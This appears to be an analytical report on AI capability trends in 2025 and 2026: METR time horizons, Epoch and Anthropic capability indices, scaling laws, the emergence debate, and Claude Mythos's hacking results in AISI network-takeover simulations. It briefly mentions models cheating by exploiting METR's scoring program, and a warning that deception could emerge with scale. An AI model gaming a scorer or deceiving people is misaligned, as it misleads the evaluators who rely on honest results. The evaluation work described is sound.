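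Outsiders can therefore check the AECI result, at least roughly, but have to take the rest on trust. METR describes the hidden evidence fairly cautiously, acknowledging that much of it can be interpreted in several ways and that its own staff and Anthropic's are unsure how to weigh it.

A speedup of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, where AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

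### Mythos as a jump, a steeper slope, or both

Anthropic's scores rose in a fairly straight line until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A forum post, *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. That eight-point gain took two months, and at the earlier rate it would have taken about six months.

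A single large step like this can look like a change in slope, depending on where the new trend line starts. Anthropic published several versions with different breakpoints. With the break at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a 1.86-fold increase. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a 4.28-fold increase. The second figure depends almost entirely on the jump to Mythos, so it is weak evidence of how fast later models would improve.

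Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, scored about one point above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in a comment on the same post. If faster research had produced Mythos, Opus 4.7 would probably have benefited too. Its score favours the view that Mythos was a one-off jump, probably because Anthropic trained a larger model.

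Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reached a similar view in the spring. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large, and a company can't keep repeating an increase like that. Todd thought the increase in size or a fluke was the most likely explanation, ahead of a real speedup in research.

Todd also noticed that Mythos was ahead of trend on Anthropic's index but on trend on Epoch AI's. He suggested this was because Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. But a reader replied that the Epoch figure came from a chart by the writer Ramez Naam, which only converted Anthropic's scores so that Mythos could appear beside other companies' models. If so, the two results don't conflict, and Mythos was a leap only by Anthropic's own standards.

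Epoch AI's later data support this. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos that Anthropic released generally in June, scored 162.5 when the industry trend was about 162.0. It was only two weeks ahead of the trend, although it scored 4.8 points higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

The early AECI figures may contain a minor scaling error. Todd had heard that Anthropic set the scale by assigning 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original June version. The October version scores 134.3 on Epoch AI's index, so this mistake would stretch the scale by about a quarter and turn a true gain of 6.3 points into eight. It would stretch the earlier trend equally, so the conversion to six months would still hold. The original Sonnet scores 130 in Kaplan's December figures, so Anthropic seems to have corrected the mistake.

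The internal models that METR plotted in November make it hard to defend a jump with no change of slope. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit that pattern, but argues that the internal ones rule it out because their results kept climbing steeply after Mythos. A jump combined with a smaller change of slope remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the points well. When the faster slope instead began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to learn to use it, it was 1.69 times the old one.

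In the redrawn charts, Anthropic's models other than Mythos improve at 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line. The two rates can't both continue for long, because the weaker models would soon overtake the stronger ones. dprkay suspects that Anthropic has been using Mythos to train its smaller models, a process called distillation, and that they are catching up. If so, part of the Opus models' recent rapid improvement is a delayed effect of the jump to Mythos.

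The most reasonable reading is that Mythos was both a jump and the start, or near the start, of a steeper trend. dprkay's fit implies a current rate of about 25 points a year, compared with METR's 29. The difference is small relative to METR's error bars, and it depends on a few points that dprkay had to interpret without knowing which models some of them represented.

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's slope changed but doubts that AI assistance is the reason. After OpenAI's speedup in 2024, its models dominated the frontier, so the industry's trend was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic caught up after its own speedup in late 2025 and became the frontier in turn. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the frontier as a whole should now be moving four times as fast as in 2023, and it isn't. The blogger also points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024,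 when the agents were still poor. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later, could explain both.

Epoch AI's public scores fit this timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 a year from there to Fable 5. The frontier as a whole kept to its trend of 14 points a year.

METR's view is closer to this than it first appears. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and it attributes about 80% of the *current* acceleration to AI. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could now be sustaining it. If Anthropic was merely catching up, its rate should fall back towards 14 points a year now that it is at the front. If its rate stays near 29, the late arrival of reinforcement learning will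 be a much weaker explanation.

### The objection that the index has no natural scale

Lewis compares ECI to IQ. Both condense many test results into one number, and the spacing between those numbers depends on a modelling choice. ECI uses a logistic curve, but other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark results just as well and would put different distances between the same models. Epoch AI also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, shifted and stretched, which is only approximately true of real benchmarks. Without this assumption, the data can be used to rank the models but not to measure the gaps between them.

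Lewis concedes that a different curve would leave the broad picture unchanged but alter fine details, such as how the step from Gemini 3 to 3.1 compares with the step from o3 to o3-pro. When a new model takes the lead, it is typically ahead by about that much. The measured gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is therefore reliable enough, but the small steps between neighbouring releases are the least reliable part of the record.

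Revisions to Epoch AI's index can reverse small leads between models. Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so scores change even when the models don't. In the earlier data, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the September data, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1. This 2.2-point swing is as large as the median step between leaders among reasoning models.

Lewis's larger worry is that people design benchmarks to suit the models of the day. Designers choose a difficulty that separates current models, and developers then aim their training at the popular tests. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at telling apart models of nearly equal ability, the index could keep rising in a straight line. An acceleration could likewise be hidden if new benchmarks became worse at it. The logistic model can in principle tell these cases apart, but only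 by assuming the shape of the curves.

dprkay raises the same possibility about AECI, whose straight lines may partly reflect the way designers and developers respond to each other. This also weakens one common argument for the acceleration of 2024, that both ECI and METR's time horizon show it, because both may have drawn on tests that happened to suit reasoning models.

One partial remedy is to keep a test fixed for years and give it to every new model under the same conditions. Of Epoch AI's four measures, WeirdML comes closest to this. It is also the only one that showed no acceleration, though it covers a single narrow skill and includes few early models. But a fixed test eventually has no questions left that are hard for new models, and METR is having this problem with its own evaluations. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities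 are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

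## The length of tasks that models can complete

METR's time horizon has a natural unit, human working time, which index points lack. GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds in 2019, and the best public models of November 2026 can complete tasks that take about a working week.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure, which begins with a set of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can check whether the result of each task is correct.

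METR then pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks, giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR (2026) estimated that using ordinary averages would increase its task lengths by about 25%.

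Next, the model tries every task six times, using software that lets it run programs and see the results. METR's staff look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program, and rescore them. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

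Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the success rate is 50%.

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points give a k of about 0.8, and the resulting curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed on about 89% of ten-minute tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. Because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a model has a fair chance on some tasks far longer than its horizon and still fails some short ones.

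The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also doesn't count a collection of short tasks as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once.

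### From two seconds to a working week

METR has changed its task set twice since the original version of March 2025. It enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR 2026) and added much longer tasks in November. The table shows which set each figure comes from, and comparisons between sets are only approximate.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (95% interval, where given) | Task set |
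|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | Original |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 9 seconds | Original |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes (4 on the enlarged set) | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) | Original |
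| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) | Enlarged |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | November 2026 |

The length of tasks that models can complete grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, doubling about every six months in both cases. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it doubled about every seven months over METR's whole record from 2019 to early 2025. At that rate, the two steps would have taken 36 and 32 months, but they took 33 and 29.

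The time horizon did not grow in proportion to training compute. OpenAI used well over 100 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and the horizon grew only about 4.5-fold. It used about 70 times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, and the horizon grew 36-fold. Horizon estimates of a few seconds are very rough, so this comparison shouldn't carry much weight, but the largest known increase in compute clearly didn't bring the largest gain.

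The jump to GPT-6 Astra was steeper than the earlier ones. Assuming a 40-hour working week, its time horizon was about 17 times GPT-5's, or a little over four doublings. At the old rate, that would have taken about 29 months, but OpenAI did it in a little over a year. The figure for Astra is third-hand, from a news report about METR's results, and the two models were tested on different sets of tasks. Even if the figure is twice the true value, the jump was well ahead of the old trend.

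### The steps between GPT-4 and GPT-5

The 25-fold gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was spread unevenly across OpenAI's releases. The figures below are METR's, from the original task set. The months of trend are calculated using a doubling time of seven months.

| Step | Time horizon | Multiple | Months of trend | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | About 5 to 9 minutes | 1.7x | 5 | 14 |
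| GPT-4o to o1 | 9 to 39 minutes | 4.3x | 15 | 7 |
| o1 to o3 | 39 to 92 minutes | 2.4x | 9 | 4 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 92 to 137 minutes | 1.5x | 4 | 4 |

OpenAI fell well behind the trend in the first 14 months, then more than caught up with its first two reasoning models. The jump to o1 stands out on this measure, as it does on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5, other public models had already achieved most of the gain. GPT-5's horizon was only a quarter longer than that of the best earlier model from any developer, xAI's Grok 4 (1 hour 50 minutes). That increase equals about two months of progress at the trend rate.

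The size of a step also depends on the success rate used to measure it. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon rose by about half, but the 80% horizon rose by only about a quarter, from 20 minutes to 25. Someone who needs a dependable assistant would have noticed a smaller improvement than the 50% horizon suggests.

### Why the doubling time fell

Most estimates since 2024 give a doubling time well below seven months. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's enlarged task set gave 131 days for the period since 2023. The latest figure, about 3.6 months, comes from reports on the November 2026 update.

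| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3x |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9x |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5x |
| Since 2023, original task set | 165 days | 4.6x |
| Since 2023, enlarged task set | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10x |

The leading explanation is the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which works well on tasks that can be checked automatically, as METR's are. The slowdown that some forecasters expected in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning became expensive, hadn't happened by November 2026.

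Reinforcement learning brought steady gains, at least up to GPT-5. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments that a large scale-up could bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but the leading model reached a little over two hours. By then, developers had trained several models much larger than GPT-4 and greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps, only progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

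Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR switched to the enlarged task set, its estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, for example, fell from nine minutes to four. Lower estimates for old models make the trend line steeper even if those for the newest models don't change.

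*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) suggests another distortion. Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of two to 30 minutes and rose about as METR assumed elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

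OpenAI's models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 (about 5 minutes) and o1 (39 minutes). The 4.3x increase from GPT-4o to o1 therefore probably overstates the improvement, as does the total increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But it can't explain the fast growth after o1, when every leading model was already past 30 minutes.

### Where the measure breaks down

After the January enlargement, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The 228 tasks also fall into about 80 families of similar problems, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

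The intervals are therefore very wide for the best models. The step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 is weak evidence for a new rate of improvement, because GPT-5's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes lies inside the interval for Opus 4.5. The step looks like a doubling in three and a half months, and *The Autonomous Frontier* presents it as the fastest sustained improvement METR had recorded. METR's enlarged task set narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, lowering its upper limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

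The problem got worse with Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the model solved so much of the task set that METR could hardly tell how far beyond it the model's ability went. If Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours, the interval for Opus 4.6 allows anything from almost no gain to a 13-fold one. METR first published an estimate of 14 hours 30 minutes, then lowered it to about 12 hours in March after correcting a curve-fitting mistake. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

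Statistical choices also change the estimates, though usually by less than the width of the intervals. In an analysis of its own statistical model, METR (2026) found that treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task would lower the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

The human times are a bigger source of error. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for a long time and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting those attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out in the ratio between two models' horizons. That ratio is therefore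 more trustworthy than either horizon.

Comparisons between models might still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the horizons of the best models would be too low relative to those of older ones. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

Another limit is that nearly all the tasks involve software. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) covers other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons grew exponentially in these areas too, but differed greatly in length between them, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work. The data for many of these areas were weaker.

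Even within software, a company can't necessarily hand over a day's work to a model with an eight-hour horizon. Some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before automation makes sense. Also, the people who do METR's tasks have no earlier knowledge of the project. An employee who knows the code would be faster, so the horizon would be shorter if measured in that employee's time.

### The update of November 2026

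In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to restore the measure's range by adding tasks that they estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended tasks. The evaluations cover only public models, so they don't measure the horizons of the stronger models that developers keep for internal use.

The length of tasks that models can complete kept growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This growth was faster than Cotra had forecast in January. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra's central guess was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

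Models did much worse on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this if reinforcement learning drove the gains, since good judgement is hard to reward automatically. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the result and welcomed the more open-ended tests.

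Internal company data suggest a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons predicted from models' benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google observed on real work. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the comparison uses extrapolated horizons, it is stronger evidence against projecting METR's trend line onto all research than against METR's measurements.

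OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. As a rough comparison, a model with a 40-hour horizon and a curve as steep as GPT-5's should complete nearly 90% of three-hour tasks on METR's set.

The growth rates agree more closely than the levels do. On a curve that steep, going from 23% to 46% in seven months means that the horizon became about 3.6 times as long. That is a doubling time of a little under four months, close to METR's latest. Naam, looking at the 80% horizon from June to October, found much slower growth than the forecasts predicted, so the agreement may hold only for tasks that the agents complete about half the time.

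## Scaling experiments: whether small steps bring small changes

Successive commercial models differ in size, training text, methods and post-training, so their scores can't show the effect of a threefold or tenfold increase in compute alone. To study that effect, researchers have trained families of models in the same way at different sizes. In these experiments, average prediction error falls smoothly as the models get larger, but scores on some individual tasks stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply.

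### The power law of loss against compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work, are now both at Anthropic. When they chose a good model size for each amount of compute, the loss followed a power law:

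L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the tokenizer. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. With that exponent, three times as much compute lowers the loss by about 5%, ten times as much by 11%, and 70 times as much (the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4) by 19%. A small increase in compute therefore brings a small change in loss, which a developer can calculate in advance.

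Nearly all later studies that fit a pure power law also find an exponent of about 0.05, according to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). But a pure power law falls towards zero, which no real model can do, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

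L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Ho and colleagues later used the other two terms to estimate efficiency gains. If a developer balances model size and the amount of training text well, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.154, so ten times as much compute removes about 30% of it.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the size and 1.8 times the text. They had studied mostly small models and had used the same training schedule for every run, so shorter runs performed worse than they could have.

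To test the new rule, Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the company's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the academic exam MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. Capability jumped clearly without any increase in compute because the balance between parameters and training text changed. The smooth curves predict the effect of scale only while a developer keeps everything else the same.

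The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that GPT-4 was too large for OpenAI to tune by trial and error, so the company needed to predict how the training run would turn out. It trained small models with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their loss on its private code. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss, and the prediction was very accurate. So loss can be predictable even across an enormous increase in compute. OpenAI claimed less about abilities, writing that it could reliably predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance from smaller models.

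### The case for sudden change

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a chart of score against compute, the line for such an ability stays near random guessing and then climbs well above it, so extending the flat part would not predict the climb.

They collected examples from published tests of several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. In most of the tests, the model saw a few worked examples in its prompt and received no extra training. Other tests measured whether a technique, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, helped at all below a certain model size.

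| Ability | Model family | Compute at which it appeared (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Scoring above chance on MMLU | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Benefiting from written-out reasoning on word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 | 68 billion |
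| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

The last row shows that people could misjudge what more compute would do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test, and its developers suspected the network's design was to blame. They suggested training a model of similar size with a different design. PaLM then passed the test with a design much like GPT-3's and about eight times the compute.

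Wei and colleagues also found that the scale at which an ability appears varies between models, so a fixed compute threshold is a poor guide to when it will arrive. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance although larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, possibly because it had better training data. They warned that risks such as inadvertent deception and producing harmful content could emerge in the same way.

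GPT-3's two largest versions had 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the larger used about 13 times as much training compute. An ability that seems to appear suddenly between them might have grown gradually, but there was no model of intermediate size to show it. Most of the recent increases in compute between successive models have been smaller than 13-fold, so these experiments don't show what a developer increasing compute threefold at a time would have seen.

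### The reply: all-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the way researchers score the answers creates the suddenness. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row and earns no partial credit, then:

full success = (success at each step)^10

| Success at each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
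| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70%, its score on the whole task hardly changes. A later, smaller improvement from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%. The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false, but it produces curves much like the published ones.

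Researchers tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When the researchers rescored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the improvement with size was smooth. They also added more test questions, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a test of 100. With the extra questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance.

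Wei and colleagues had already noted that marking only the final answer could disguise gradual progress, and they found that the loss on six tasks improved in models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought this explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where an answer has only one step. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing, since the mark changes only when the right option becomes the most probable. They rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

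They also counted claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. This is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because those measures might also account for most of the collection's results. Rescoring the same answers changes only the marks, so it isolates the effect of the measure much better.

### Why the reply does not settle the safety question

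For some tasks, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A hacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to enter a bank's network has not entered it. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that Jason Wei defended the original findings in a similar way, saying that only the right answer counts in arithmetic. The computer scientist Tianshi Li said that the reply to those findings gives no way to predict which measures will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, said that some jumps remain even with one-step tasks and continuous measures.

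The ten-step example illustrates Li's point. If each step is a single token, raising accuracy from 80% to 95% per step cuts the loss on those tokens from 0.22 to 0.05. At the rate that loss on general text falls in Kaplan and colleagues' law, this would take trillions of times more compute. Even with the steeper exponent for avoidable loss, it would take about 14,000 times more. Since abilities appeared between models about 13 times apart, the loss on those tasks must have fallen far faster than the average loss. The average loss can therefore fall smoothly while giving almost no indication of when a specific task will become easy.

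With an 80% chance of success at each step, a model completes the ten-step task in about 11% of attempts, which might look tolerable in a safety test. But someone who can try 20 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. A model can therefore be dangerous well before it is reliable, and a test with only a few attempts may miss the danger.

Partial credit is still useful to a developer. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time has learned most of the task, whatever its final score, and its developer can see that the next model might finish it. The reply makes a good case for measuring steps separately, but a working attack still arrives suddenly.

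### Predicting particular abilities, 2024 to 2026

Later research has tried to forecast scores on specific tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted task performance against pretraining loss instead of compute, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. Loss predicted performance, but on some tasks performance began to improve only once loss fell below a threshold. A developer who knows the threshold can estimate the compute needed to reach it, but researchers find the threshold by training a model that crosses it. The paper also cautions that past trends may not hold for larger models.

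Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by predicting benchmark scores directly from the training budget. When they fixed the ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. We would expect this from the step-by-step formula. If full success is the per-step rate raised to the tenth power, its logarithm is minus ten times the loss per step, so a power law in the loss becomes a power law in log accuracy. The result covers popular benchmarks and a fixed recipe, which leaves out most of post-training.

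Scores on single tasks change less regularly with scale. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that some improve steadily, others level off, and some get worse. They argue that no simple formula fits all these shapes, so they trained a small neural network to extend each task's curve from its earlier scores and the loss on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve.

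That is an improvement, but an average can hide a large error on a single task, which is what a safety team worries about. If the method missed one task by 60 points and the other 65 by about one point each, the average error would still be close to two points. The network also learned from published open models, so the results don't show how well it would work for a frontier model larger than any of them.

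Recent overviews leave the dispute open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the unpredictability of these abilities as a reason why it is hard to extrapolate from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their suddenness as contested and contrasts the jumps in accuracy with the smooth curves for loss.

### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

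The best-documented case at the frontier is Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in June and distinguished between finding a flaw in software and building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw.

The evidence of a jump is strong for exploits. Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend on an index that combines about 15 hacking tests, and much of the gain came from the newer, harder tests. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked alike on some older tests because both scored near the maximum.

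All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the whole jump. Mythos made large gains on both ExploitGym, which gives a point only if the model takes control of the target program, and ExploitBench, which gives credit for each of 16 stages on the way there.

It is less clear whether Mythos is much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code, so some of the rise probably came from more searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos and found only one minor flaw, and it also raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos was mainly better at judging which were serious and at avoiding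 false alarms. Being able to build exploits helps with this, because a model can use an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports both partial and full success on the same attack, which is rare. The attack takes over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, the first model to do so.

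The step-by-step formula provides a check on these results. If all 32 steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, a model that averages 16 steps succeeds at each step about 95% of the time and should finish about 22% of its attempts. A model that averages 22 steps succeeds at each step about 98% of the time and should finish about 46%.

| Model | Average steps | Predicted full successes in 10 | Actual full successes in 10 |
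|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | about 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | about 5 | 3 |

The predictions are somewhat high but close enough to be useful. They are perhaps high because some later steps are harder than the rest, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. Opus 4.6's average was already a sign that a full takeover might be near, which could not be seen from its count of full successes.

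In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower. According to Epoch AI, AISI later reported that the version released in April finished it in three of ten attempts. AISI probably ran the first evaluation on an earlier version from partway through training. If so, the model went from no full successes to some during the last part of a single training run.

These results don't show that Mythos could defeat a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But Mythos was still improving with more computing time when AISI stopped at its limit of 100 million tokens, so the results may understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

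### Predictable totals and unpredictable abilities

In November, OpenAI matched levels of pretraining loss to abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, according to Mowshowitz, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which ability would appear at which level. But Sanmi Koyejo, the senior researcher on the mirage study, told Quanta that the transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for.

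Both views can be right because one concerns total scores and the other concerns individual tasks. If a collection has 120 tasks, each of which goes from impossible to easy within a few weeks, and models master one task a month on average, the total score rises in a nearly straight line. A forecaster can then confidently say that models will master about 12 more tasks next year. But the forecaster can't tell from that line whether breaking into a network will be the first of the 12, the last, or a task that models still can't do in five years.

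The Mythos models fit this pattern. On Epoch AI's general index, Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, was only two weeks ahead of the industry trend. On the hacking index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of a trend that began in early 2025. Mowshowitz judged that Mythos did not break the general trend, given its greater size and the time since the previous model, but that its hacking had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary". A company that planned its safeguards around the general trend would have been well prepared for the model's overall ability, but late in preparing for hacking, its most dangerous ability.

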